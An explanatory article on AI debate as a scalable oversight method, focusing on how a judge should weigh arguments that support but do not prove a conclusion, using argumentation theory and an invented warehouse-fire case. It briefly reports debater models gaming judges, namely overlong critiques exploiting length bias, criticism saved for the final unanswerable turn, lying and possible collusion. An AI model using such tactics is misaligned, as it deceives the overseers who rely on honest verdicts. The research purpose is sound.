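# Judging arguments that support a conclusion without proving it, in AI debate and oversight

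## AI debate and the judge's task

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the better answer. Researchers developed the method for questions whose answers the judge cannot check directly. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one, and developers can train the robot on that person's approval. A long research report or a large computer program is harder to evaluate, because it may contain a flaw the person would never notice. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to find the flaw and point it out.

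AI debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The success of debate depends heavily on how the judge decides. Outside mathematics, most arguments debaters can offer make a conclusion more likely without proving it, so the judge needs a way to decide how much weight to give them.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner by following a winning rule, an instruction in ordinary language such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The researchers considered rewarding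 both debaters when both seemed honest, but worried that the two could then collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better to the judge because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Neither debater has compared the beaches or mentioned Alaska's summer weather, because they follow a single line of argument and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, since Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

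Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A full explanation of why a move is best would require a tree of possible continuations too large for any spectator to read. But one game between two strong players is good evidence about the move, and a novice can judge that game by counting the score. OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which introduced the work to a wider audience, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

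The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers accepted that only experiments could show where this holds, and they ran a small one with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, could see only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had an honest debater and a liar each commit to a digit and take turns revealing pixels, and the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. This result is encouraging, but neither debater could lie about a pixel. The experiment tested whether rivals choose informative evidence, and did not address how a judge should treat a statement that may be false or irrelevant.

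### What the verdict is for

In the original proposal, the judge's verdict is a training signal. Developers run many debates and adjust the debaters to do more of whatever won. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model in this way on mathematics problems. The same model wrote each solution and, as the critic, argued that it was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, since debate is meant for tasks where no such answers exist.

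The verdict can also serve as a safety check on a system already in use. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes training methods that make honesty a model's best strategy from mechanisms that catch a model saying something false or doing something bad. Debate serves the second purpose when a judge hears arguments about a proposed action and blocks the action if the critic wins.

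A wrong verdict in a safety check lets one bad answer through or stops one good one, but in training the model learns from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that a learner cannot always average out a judge's occasional errors. For any constant *d* greater than 1, they construct learning problems in which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge's feedback is wrong in *k* rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. These are worst cases, and ordinary training may be less sensitive to errors.

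### Recursion and the long sum

When the full reasoning behind an answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters can use recursion. They narrow the debate to one disputed sub-claim, and the judge decides the whole debate on that sub-claim.

Suppose the judge can only add two numbers and look up one entry in a list. The list is 4, 7, 1, 9, 3, 8, 2, 6, which totals 40, but Alice claims that the total is 42. The rules require her to state the total of each half, so she says 21 and 21, and the judge confirms that these add up to 42. The first half does total 21, but the second totals 19, so Bob disputes the second. Alice must then split that half into pairs, and she gives their totals as 11 and 10. The judge confirms that these add up to 21. Bob disputes the last pair. Alice says its numbers are 2 and 8, but the judge looks up the last entry and finds that it is 6, not 8, so Bob wins.

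Alice could have put the false amount in the first half or spread it over both, but at least one half had to be false, because the true halves add up to 40. If she had claimed 40 at the start, she could have given a true figure at every stage, and Bob would have found no error. The procedure also scales well to long lists. Halving a list of 1,024 numbers ten times leaves a single entry, so the judge performs ten additions and looks up one number, while adding the whole list would take 1,023 additions. Irving and colleagues used the same method to count the prime numbers below some very large number. Bob keeps pointing to a half of the range in which Alice's count is wrong, until the judge has only one number to test.

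Recursion works on sums because the judge can check every step without trusting either debater, and the steps together entail the total. If both sub-totals are right and the judge adds them correctly, the total must be right. So if the total is wrong, at least one sub-total is wrong, and that sub-total has a wrong figure beneath it, and so on down to an entry the judge can see.

Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm and assumes that the algorithm decides each step correctly.

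More recent theory allows looser ways of combining sub-claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule "if every sub-claim is true, the claim is true" as the classic strategy and extends debate to other rules. In its example, an AI system doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the judge will accept this if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it, so one bad paper no longer defeats the claim. However, all parties agree on the majority rule before the debate starts, and the mathematics still requires that correct answers about the papers yield the correct answer about the claim. Two researchers might disagree about whether a majority of papers is a good test of a statistical assumption, but the protocol assumes that it is.

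### Persuasion, support and truth

An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises, the statements offered as reasons, are true. Each step in the sum is valid. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion, as in "All mammals lay eggs, cats are mammals, so cats lay eggs".

A judge can often check whether a conclusion follows from agreed premises without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice then denies that this free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see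 that she is wrong.

In a non-deductive argument, the premises support the conclusion, but the conclusion could be false even if the premises are true. "The streets are wet, so it rained last night" is non-deductive, because a street-cleaning truck could have wet the streets. The argument's form does little to help the judge assess its strength, so the judge has to know something about rain, streets and trucks. A consideration is a single reason that counts for or against a conclusion without settling it. For example, Bali's warmth is a consideration in favour of going there.

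The judge also has to distinguish whether an argument persuades, whether it supports its conclusion, and whether that conclusion is true. Any one of these can hold without the others.

An argument can persuade a judge without supporting its conclusion. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic had no word limit, and its critiques grew much longer. It began to win on almost every problem because the judge model favoured long texts, even though the length of a critique is no reason to think that a solution is wrong.

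Good support can also fail to persuade. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A manager who is sure that an old supplier is honest may see five invoices for the same delivery and still side with the supplier.

Whether an argument supports its conclusion is a different question from whether the conclusion is true. If somebody draws a ball without looking from a bag of 99 white balls and one black one, the bag's contents strongly support the conclusion that the ball is white, even though it will occasionally be black. The argument "Paris is the capital of France because its name has five letters" has a true conclusion, but the reason given does not support it.

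Persuasion does not reliably lead judges to the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of AI judges deliberate. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they gave up a wrong answer for the right one. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels, but it suggests that a judge's feeling of conviction is a poor guide to the truth in at least some settings.

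The judge cannot reward truth directly, since a judge who could see the truth would not need a debate. The vote automatically rewards persuasion, because judges vote for the debater who persuades them. But the judge can examine how well the arguments support a conclusion. From here on, a "standard" means the test a judge applies to decide whether that support is good enough.

Judges may skip this examination. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge model on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three pairings. In the other two, the judges checked the proposed solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the failure came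 from the judges' habits. These puzzles also allowed decisive checks, such as finding an input on which a program gives the wrong output, but many questions do not.

### A fire in a warehouse

An invented case will serve as the example throughout. A warehouse has burned, and the question is whether the fire started in the electrical panel or at the dock heater. Alice argues for the panel and Bob for the heater. They have three facts to work with:

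- The deepest burns are near the panel.
- The panel failed an inspection six months before the fire.
- A worker smelled kerosene at the dock just before the fire.

Even together, the three facts don't prove whether the heater or the panel started the fire, because they are consistent with both explanations. The heater may have started the fire, which then burned longest near the panel because more stock was there, while the fault found in the inspection played no part. Or the panel may have started it, and the kerosene came from a can somebody had knocked over.

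Recursion helps little here because there is no false claim for Bob to uncover, as there was in the sum. He can dispute the burns, the inspection and the worker's account in turn, and the judge will find each claim true. Even a false claim would not settle the matter the way one false entry in the sum refuted Alice's total. If the worker had only smelled paint, the case for the heater would be weaker, but the fire might still have started there.

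Alice and Bob disagree about how much each fact counts and how the three combine, and the judge cannot settle this by looking up an entry in a list. Irving and colleagues themselves doubted that narrowing a debate to one consideration would always give the right result when the considerations do not simply add up. Debate also has trouble with some very long arguments, in which neither debater can find an error that both know is there, but in the warehouse case the difficulty arises with three short facts that nobody denies.

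The judge must still decide the case when neither side can prove its conclusion. If the judge insists on proof, neither side will ever win, however good the evidence becomes, and the debaters will learn nothing about which arguments are better. But rewarding the more convincing speaker will train both debaters to be convincing, whether or not they are right. The judge therefore needs another standard for arguments that support a conclusion without proving it.

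## How an argument can support a conclusion without entailing it

Reasoning can justify a conclusion without being deductively valid. It is reasonable to expect dropped keys to fall, for example, even though a tornado might carry them off. Philosophers long held that good reasoning had to be deductively valid. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the decline of that view to the 1960s, when philosophers recognized how much familiar reasoning justifies its conclusions without meeting that standard.

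A deductively valid argument stays valid when premises are added to it. For example, if the two halves of a list total 21 and 19, the whole list totals 40, no matter what else the judge learns. But new information can remove a non-deductive argument's support for its conclusion, even if all its premises are still true. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible.

### Four forms of argument

A generalisation from cases draws a conclusion about a whole group from a sample. Pollock imagines observers who have seen a number of swans, all white, and conclude that all swans are white. Then they travel to Australia and see a black one. They have to give up the conclusion, but they have no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white.

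The strength of a generalisation depends on its subject as well as on the number of cases, as the philosopher J. Anthony Blair points out in the essay collection *Rigour and Reason* (Windsor Studies in Argumentation, 2020). Catching a fish on the first cast is poor evidence that a lake is full of fish, but touching red-hot coals once is enough to learn that they burn. Both arguments have the same form, generalising from a single case.

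An inference to the best explanation starts from some facts and concludes that their best explanation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who argues that the defendant's guilt is the most plausible explanation of the evidence. Alice reasons the same way when she says that the fire started at the panel, since that would explain why the deepest burns are there.

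Which explanation is best depends on what needs explaining. The panel would explain why the burns are deepest at that spot and not at the dock. It is a weaker explanation of why the warehouse burned on this night and not in the previous six months, since the panel had failed its inspection long before. A kerosene leak would explain the timing better. Alice and Bob could also both be wrong. The judge hears only about the panel and the heater, so if a cigarette started the fire, the better of the two explanations is still false. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had a similar worry about this form of argument in general, because a hypothesis can explain the facts well without being true.

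A presumptive argument gives the judge a reason to accept a conclusion for the time being, subject to objections. The standard example is argument from expert opinion. If a fire investigator says that the panel started the fire, the judge has a reason to believe it, but investigators make mistakes. Douglas Walton, who catalogued many patterns of everyday argument, points out in *Rigour and Reason* that treating this pattern as deductive would imply that experts are never wrong.

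Several separate reasons often bear on one question, some for a conclusion and some against it. In 1971, the philosopher Carl Wellman called this kind of reasoning "conductive". According to *Wellman and Govier on Weighing Considerations in Conductive Pro and Contra Arguments*, the name suggests an orchestra conductor bringing many instruments together. In one of Wellman's examples, reproduced in ICAR's *Conductive Argument*, a parent ought to take a child to a film, even though there is a lawn to mow, because the film suits children and closes the next day. People who accept all of these considerations may still disagree about which side is stronger.

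Wellman defined conductive reasoning as reasoning about an individual case without appeal to other cases. The warehouse argument fits this definition only loosely, because you have to know how other fires have behaved to see that burns near a panel point to the panel. The philosopher Trudy Govier later dropped this restriction and required only that the premises bear on the conclusion separately and without settling it. Her definition covers the warehouse argument.

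Philosophers still dispute how to describe these arguments. Govier, in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, lists the talk of "weighing" and "balancing" reasons among the disputed points. Hitchcock (2013), in *Appeals to Considerations*, accepts that the form of argument exists but finds the metaphor of weighing misleading. A judge also has reason to be cautious about the metaphor, because scales give a reading, but no instrument does that for a burn mark and a smell unless someone first puts a number on the strength of each.

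### Linked and convergent premises

Linked premises support a conclusion only together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer." The argument also assumes that George is not very strong, and neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. Convergent premises each support a conclusion independently. The same entry describes an argument with three such premises for the conclusion that the medieval philosopher William of Sherwood was probably a master at the University of Paris.

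Losing a premise affects the two arguments differently. If George turns out to be a champion weightlifter, the murderer's strength no longer helps to clear him, and the whole argument fails. If historians had to discard one of the reasons about William of Sherwood, the other two would still support the conclusion, though it would be less secure.

The sub-totals in Alice's false sum were linked, so Bob could refute her total by finding one wrong figure. Her two reasons for blaming the panel are convergent. If the burns were no deeper near the panel than anywhere else, the failed inspection would still be some reason to suspect the panel.

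A single reason can also contain linked premises. Bob's argument from the kerosene depends on the worker's report being true and on the heater burning kerosene. If the heater is electric, the smell isn't evidence against it, even if the worker is honest.

A judge who treats convergent reasons as linked can let Bob win by refuting only one of several good reasons. The opposite mistake lets a debater keep credit for an argument after one of its necessary premises has been refuted.

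### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is a further claim that removes or reduces the support an argument gives. Pollock distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion, without giving any reason to think the conclusion is false.

Pollock illustrates the difference with an ornithologist called Herbert, who says that not all swans are white. His statement is a rebutting defeater for the claim that all swans are white. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. The listener no longer has a reason to rely on Herbert, but has no reason to think his claim is false either, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Simon's statement is therefore an undercutting defeater.

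In the warehouse case, the smell of kerosene is a rebutting defeater for Alice's argument because it gives a reason to think that the fire started at the heater. Suppose Bob then finds from the inspection report that the panel failed over a missing warning label, and that the inspector had no complaint about the wiring. Alice told the truth about the failed inspection, but a missing label cannot start a fire. The report therefore undercuts her argument, because the failed inspection no longer supports her conclusion.

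The missing label takes away one of Alice's reasons, which leaves the judge with the burns on one side and the kerosene on the other, as if there had been no inspection. This improves Bob's position relative to Alice's, but it isn't evidence for the heater. A rebutting defeater works in both directions, since the burns count against the heater just as the kerosene counts against the panel, while an undercutting defeater works in only one direction. The burns and the kerosene give the judge no reason to doubt what the inspector wrote.

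Pollock called defeaters that weaken an argument without destroying it "diminishers". If the inspector had found a loose wire and an electrician had later tightened it, the failed inspection would still give the argument some support, because it suggests that nobody was looking after the panel. Ihnen Jory, in *Sobre derrotadores y atenuantes en John Pollock*, finds conceptual problems in Pollock's account of defeaters and diminishers and proposes defining both as speech acts, things people do by saying something. The proposal suits debate, where a defeater usually has no effect until a debater states it. The other debater can then attack it, for example by showing that Bob's inspection report concerns a different panel.

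### Making every argument valid

Nobody can undercut a deductively valid argument, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises. Some philosophers would therefore make every argument valid by adding whatever premise the speaker left out. Pollock considers the tradition behind this idea thoroughly discredited, but it still has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on argument names Leo Groarke as someone who treats deductive validity as the main test of a correct argument.

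The proposal works well for the argument about George. Once somebody writes in the premise that George is not very strong, the conclusion follows, and anyone can check the new premise by finding out how much George can lift. It works badly for Alice's argument, which would become:

- The deepest burns are near the panel.
- The panel failed an inspection six months before the fire.
- If these facts hold, the panel caused the fire.
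- Therefore, the panel caused the fire.

This argument is valid. Bob accepts the two facts but rejects the added premise, as anyone who blames the heater would. Since the facts are true, the added premise can be true only if the panel caused the fire. Alice has therefore made her argument valid by adding a premise that the judge cannot establish without first settling the question under debate.

Alice could try a premise that the judge can test, such as "Whenever the deepest burns are near a panel that failed an inspection, the panel caused the fire." But one exception in the fire records would refute it. If she adds "usually", she can conclude at most that the panel probably caused the fire. Bob can then argue in the same way that fires that follow a smell of kerosene at a heater usually start there, so the heater probably caused this one. Both generalisations could be true, but the panel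 and the heater cannot each be the probable cause. Valid arguments with true premises never lead to contradictory conclusions, so Alice's argument is no longer valid once she adds "usually".

Strict rules about what to believe have the same problem. Knoks (2020), in *Defeasibility in Epistemology*, considers one rule that people ought to believe what they perceive and another that they ought to believe outstanding testimony. If an object looks red and an extremely reliable source says it is blue, the rules require a person to believe both that it is red and that it is blue. Knoks describes two repairs. One adds an "unless" clause to each rule to cover exceptions. The other weakens the rules so that perception and testimony each provide a reason for a belief instead of requiring it.

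Neither repair is enough to prove that the panel is to blame. If Alice's added premise has an "unless" clause, the judge must first establish that no exception applies, and a kerosene fire at the heater would be an exception. If the premise provides only a reason, her argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that there is a reason to suspect the panel, which Bob can accept while still blaming the heater.

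For arguments with reasons on both sides, some theorists add an "on-balance" premise that the reasons for the conclusion outweigh the reasons against it. Govier held that anyone who admits the opposing reasons and still draws the conclusion is committed to this premise. Hans Hansen, another philosopher of argument, tried to derive it from the meaning of "even though". Yun Xie objects in *Rigour and Reason* that "I agree to take a walk even though I am tired" sets a conclusion against a reason, so it cannot show that one reason is stronger than another. Xie finds a better basis in another part of Hansen's analysis, which holds that a speaker who admits a reason to doubt a claim but still makes it must give the audience a reason strong enough to remove the doubt. On this account, Alice takes on the on-balance premise when she concedes that the worker smelled kerosene, but the judge still has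 to find out whether the premise is true.

Defenders of validity can reply that writing out the missing premise at least shows an opponent where to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic discusses a Humane Society coordinator who supported a prison sentence for a dogfight organizer, arguing that the usual minor penalties would not deter such people. The argument assumes that penalties should deter crime and that prison would deter it better. Once somebody states these assumptions, a critic can answer that penalties should aim at restitution instead.

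This benefit depends on which premise the speaker adds. Alice's argument from the inspection assumes that the inspector found a fault that could start a fire. If she has to state that assumption, Bob knows to ask for the report, and he will discover the missing label. The premise "if these facts hold, the panel caused the fire" gives him no such lead. The same entry suggests that in many situations the best premise to add is the weakest one that connects the stated premises to the conclusion. If the connection has to be deductively valid, the weakest premise is always the "if these facts hold" statement, which helps an opponent least. A judge would do better to ask the debaters for the specific assumptions behind each step than to require valid arguments.

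### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises

Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair's textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) proposed a test for good arguments that does not require validity. The premises must be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Acceptable premises are true or otherwise reasonable to accept. Relevant premises give the conclusion at least some support, and sufficient premises give it enough support to justify accepting it.

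The test separates different faults in an argument. If Alice claimed without a witness that the panel had been sparking all week, her premise would not be acceptable. The failed inspection is acceptable, because nobody denies it, but it stops being relevant once Bob reveals the missing label. The burns are acceptable and relevant, which leaves the judge with the original question of whether they are sufficient, given the smell of kerosene.

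The main objection is that Johnson and Blair left "sufficient" undefined. The rhetoric scholar Christian Kock argues that the word either has no clear meaning or means that the premises entail the conclusion, in which case it adds nothing to "valid". He also objects that sufficiency is all or nothing (a traveller either has sufficient time to catch a plane or does not), whereas reasons vary in strength.

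Blair argues that premises are sufficient when it would be unreasonable to reject the conclusion or insist on more evidence, even if one can imagine more. For example, criminal courts convict people on evidence that doesn't entail their guilt, and medical researchers accept that a drug works after independently replicated double-blind trials. He also argues that sufficiency comes in degrees, as when an income is more or less enough to support a mortgage. The word "sufficient" is vague, he says, but like other vague words it has clear cases as well as disputed ones.

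This reply shows that the word has a use, but it helps little with the fire, one of the disputed cases. A judge who doesn't know whether the evidence is sufficient is unlikely to know whether rejecting the conclusion would be unreasonable. The support people demand also varies with the stakes. Criminal courts, for example, demand more than civil ones.

Kock raises another difficulty, which matters more in a debate, that both sides can have good arguments. In his example, Dick and Jane are looking at an armchair that they agree is comfortable and ugly. Dick wants to buy it because it is comfortable, and Jane refuses to have it in the house because it is ugly. If a good argument must have sufficient premises, it seems that they cannot both have one.

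Blair once held, similarly, that an argument is not sufficient while a good argument against its conclusion remains unrefuted. Under that rule, neither Alice nor Bob would have a sufficient argument until one of them had dealt with the other's evidence. He now argues instead that people can have sufficient grounds to conclude that something is a good reason for an action even when they also have good reasons against the action. If good arguments on both sides are all they have to go on, they may have to toss a coin. He also concedes that no test of arguments can settle a difference in taste like Dick and Jane's.

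Kock aims most of his objections at arguments about what to do, but the cause of a fire is a question of fact, so Alice and Bob cannot both be right about it, whatever they prefer. Kock's objections apply more directly when a judge must decide whether to let an AI system take a proposed action, because the debaters may agree on all its effects but disagree about how much each one matters.

Kock would replace sufficiency with weight, which comes in degrees. A judge could then prefer the stronger of two insufficient arguments, but would still need a way to tell which one is stronger. Blair himself, looking back after thirty years in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, concludes that the original test's three criteria still have a place, but "in much-modified roles".

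### Critical questions

Walton's critical questions give the judge a more definite task. Each common pattern of argument has a list of questions about its usual weak points. Once someone asks one, the argument loses its standing until the speaker answers satisfactorily. Blair accepts that the premises of a defeasible argument can be sufficient if its critical questions have good answers, so the lists also partly explain what "sufficient" means.

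Suppose Alice cites Rivera, a fire investigator, who says that the panel started the fire. Walton lists six questions for an argument from expert opinion, and Bob can ask all of them:

1. How knowledgeable is the expert? Rivera may have investigated hundreds of fires or may have qualified last month.
2. Is the expert's field the right one? A specialist in forest fires may know little about electrical panels.
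3. What did the expert actually say? Alice says that Rivera blamed the panel, but Rivera may have written only that a fire starting at the panel would be consistent with the burns.
4. Is the expert personally trustworthy? If Rivera works for the company that made the heater, Rivera has a motive to blame the panel.
5. Do other experts agree? A second investigator may have examined the warehouse and blamed the heater.
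6. Does the expert's claim rest on evidence? Rivera may have taken the panel apart or may have seen only a few photographs.

The answers can damage Alice's argument in different ways. If Rivera is inexperienced, works in the wrong field, has a motive to mislead or lacks evidence, Bob has an undercutting defeater. If a second investigator blames the heater, Bob has a rebutting defeater. If Rivera never blamed the panel, one of Alice's premises is false, and because the premises of this pattern are linked, the argument fails even if Rivera is an expert.

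Asking about the evidence can also show that Alice has counted the same reason twice. If Rivera blamed the panel only because it had failed its inspection, Rivera's expert opinion adds little to what the judge already knew. The missing label then undercuts both the inspection and Rivera's opinion.

Some AI judges might benefit from asking these questions about the debaters. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, some judges treated a critic's disagreement as testimony. If they had asked how knowledgeable the critic was and what evidence it had, they might have checked the solutions themselves.

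The questions also give debaters a way to stall. Bob can ask all six in a few lines, while Alice may need a page to answer each one. If every question suspends her argument and her space is limited, she can lose a good argument to doubts Bob has no grounds for. A judge could prevent this by requiring Bob to give some reason for each doubt, such as evidence that Rivera has worked for the heater company. But this requirement would sometimes protect a bad expert, because Alice may be the only debater who knows about Rivera's employer.

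Even good answers to all six questions may leave the case undecided. Rivera may be an honest specialist in electrical fires who took the panel apart, and the worker may still have smelled kerosene at the dock. The questions test only Alice's argument, so the judge also has to compare it with Bob's to name a winner.

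## Rules for deciding which debater wins

The 2018 proposal's rule for choosing a winner favours the debater who says the most useful true thing. This gives the judge little help in the warehouse example, where Alice and Bob have both said true and useful things. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked what a better rule would have to achieve. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, replied with rules of their own.

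### Three requirements

Demski's first requirement is that the rule should make honest argument the equilibrium, a state of training in which neither debater can gain by arguing dishonestly. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would reach this state and stay there, but they also described how training might leave it. Debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the next debater that lies.

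The rule must also give a useful signal before training reaches the equilibrium. Early on, both debaters argue badly. If the verdicts don't favour a slightly better argument over a slightly worse one, the debaters have no way to improve, even if the rule would work perfectly once they argued well.

Finally, people must be able to follow the rule, perhaps with some coaching. Demski wanted this to hold both early in training, when the judge reads a lot of nonsense, and late, when the debaters are usually right and the judge may be tempted to stop checking.

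### Voting for the side that seems right

Under the simplest rule, the judge votes for whichever side seems more likely to be right. Demski would be happy with this rule if it worked, but he argues that it fails both early and late in training.

Suppose Bob blames the heater, Alice disagrees, and the judge already suspects the heater. Alice explains the burn marks carefully and Bob rambles. If Alice doesn't quite change the judge's mind, an honest judge votes for Bob, so training rewards his rambling. Demski sees the same problem in high-school debate, where the topics are so familiar that judges rarely hear anything new. If they voted on their own opinions, good arguments would often go unrewarded.

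An honest judge also has no simple way to punish a lie. If Bob shows that Alice invented a witness, her case weakens, but the judge still needs some evidence that the heater started the fire. When both debaters lie often, catching one of them in a lie is weak evidence about which answer is right.

Recursion also works less well. When Alice splits a long sum into halves, the judge can believe her sub-totals only because Bob would expose a false one. Until Bob learns to do that, the judge has no reason to believe them, and Alice gains nothing by splitting the sum. A judge who never learns to trust the debaters has the same difficulty even after training, because the judge has checked only a few small steps and has just the debaters' word for the rest.

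Trusting the debaters causes a different problem. Demski considered debates in which one debater answers first and the other must give a different answer. If training has gone well, the first answer is nearly always right, and the judge knows it. When the second debater catches the first in a lie, the judge may treat the lie as a minor mistake on a side issue and vote for the first answer anyway. The first debater can then lie without losing, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but wanted to see the argument for it.

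Kosoy defended the honest vote. Developers could first train the debaters on human debates, so that they would not have to learn from wins and losses alone early in training. The system could also observe people for a long time and learn to predict their behaviour, including how a judge will rule. Kosoy suggested handling the trusting judge by asking yes-or-no questions and assigning each debater a side, so that speaking first would not indicate who is right.

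Demski agreed that assigning sides greatly reduced his worries. But one debater then always has to defend the wrong answer, so no equilibrium exists in which both are honest. Success depends instead on whether the other debater can expose false claims convincingly in the time available. Demski also relayed Misha Yagudin's objection that questions that seem to be yes-or-no often have answers such as "it depends" or "both are wrong". For example, if a cigarette started the warehouse fire, neither assigned side is right.

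Kosoy proposed another version for debaters who choose their own answers. The judge states how probable each answer is, and each debater receives the probability of its own answer minus the probability of its rival's. Demski objected that two debaters who gave the same answer would both receive zero and learn nothing. Kosoy replied that they would still have a reason to explore, since a better answer would receive more than zero, but conceded that neither would gain by finding faults in the shared answer. Kosoy also conceded that a judge who keeps seeing good answers might get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments.

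Much of Demski's case concerns reasoning too long for the judge to read. Kosoy thought debate would be useful even without such reasoning, because an AI system could still find answers far faster than people and then explain them in full. Demski was more comfortable with this modest aim, although Christiano mostly cared about the ambitious one. The warehouse example fits Kosoy's version, since a judge can take in all three facts without trusting either debater. But telling the judge to vote for the more likely cause doesn't help the judge work out which one that is.

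### Letting an unanswered statement stand

High-school debate has a rule that depends less on the judge's opinion. The judge accepts a statement if nobody opposes it and rejects it if the other side refutes it, unless somebody refutes the refutation. This rule would solve part of the problem with early training. If Alice answers Bob's point about the kerosene and he has no reply, she gets credit for the answer even if the judge still suspects the heater.

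Demski nevertheless called it a terrible rule, because it rewards whoever has the last word. Suppose Bob says in the final speech that the warehouse's electricity was off that night. Alice might have a meter reading that proves him wrong, but she has no turn left to present it, so the judge must accept Bob's statement and the panel is cleared.

Organisers of human debates have had decades to deal with this problem. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and colleges, and proposes borrowing some of its rules. Two teams of two argue for and against a proposal. Each speaker gives a "constructive" speech, which lasts eight minutes in high schools, and later a five-minute "rebuttal". A three-minute cross-examination follows each constructive speech. Judges usually treat a point that the other team fails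 to answer (a "dropped" point) as conceded.

The format limits the advantage of speaking last. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in their rebuttals, so a judge would ignore Bob's late claim about the electricity. The team arguing for the proposal speaks first and last to compensate for having to prove its case, but earlier in the debate the other team gives a constructive speech and a rebuttal in a row. In high schools, this leaves the proposing team five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of argument.

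The 2026 proposal responds to experiments in which one AI system proposed a solution and another criticised it. The critics learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. A ban on new arguments would remove the reward for waiting, provided the judge can recognise a new argument. If Alice first mentions in her rebuttal that the burns near the panel go right through the floor, the judge has to decide whether she is introducing new evidence or explaining her earlier point about the burns.

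Policy debate also shows how people exploit such rules. Many debaters read aloud at about 300 words a minute, or 2,400 words in an eight-minute speech. When every unanswered point counts, a team benefits from making more points than its opponents have time to answer. A language model can produce points even faster, so AI debates would need to limit the length of arguments instead of the time.

Former competitors who replied to the proposal thought that people could learn more about failures than about solutions from human debate. David Africa, who has won and judged major parliamentary debate tournaments, said that debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them. Ethan Elasky, a former school debater who now studies AI debate, said that the most competitive formats had become games in which debaters often don't debate the announced topic. The proposal's author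 agreed that many arguments in policy debate are ridiculous, but said that people had spent decades refining its rules, so they are worth comparing with simpler ones.

Elasky suggested other ways to stop debaters from holding arguments back. The rules could require each argument to appear in the first speech or to respond directly to something new, or both debaters could speak at the same time. A debater could also give up a little of its reward for another round. Barnes and Christiano had introduced this option in *Debate update* (2020) to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question forever. If Bob makes his false claim about the electricity at the end, Alice can give up some reward for one more turn and produce the meter reading.

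Even with these repairs, an unanswered statement shows only that the other side did not answer it. Alice may have had no reply to the point about the kerosene because she had no access to the dock. Demski later worked out a more careful version in which the judge scores each reply.

### The first falsehood loses

A judge could instead punish lying directly, by ruling against the first debater to say something false. If neither debater does, the judge votes for the side that seems right. The judge decides whether a statement is false, perhaps with the help of the opponent's arguments. Demski took the idea from the vacation debate in the 2018 proposal, where Alice loses as soon as she switches from Alaska to Hawaii.

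He liked the rule at first because it favors the debater who stays honest longer. A debater who is honest for five statements beats one who lies in the second, so training should lengthen the honest part of the debate until no lies are left.

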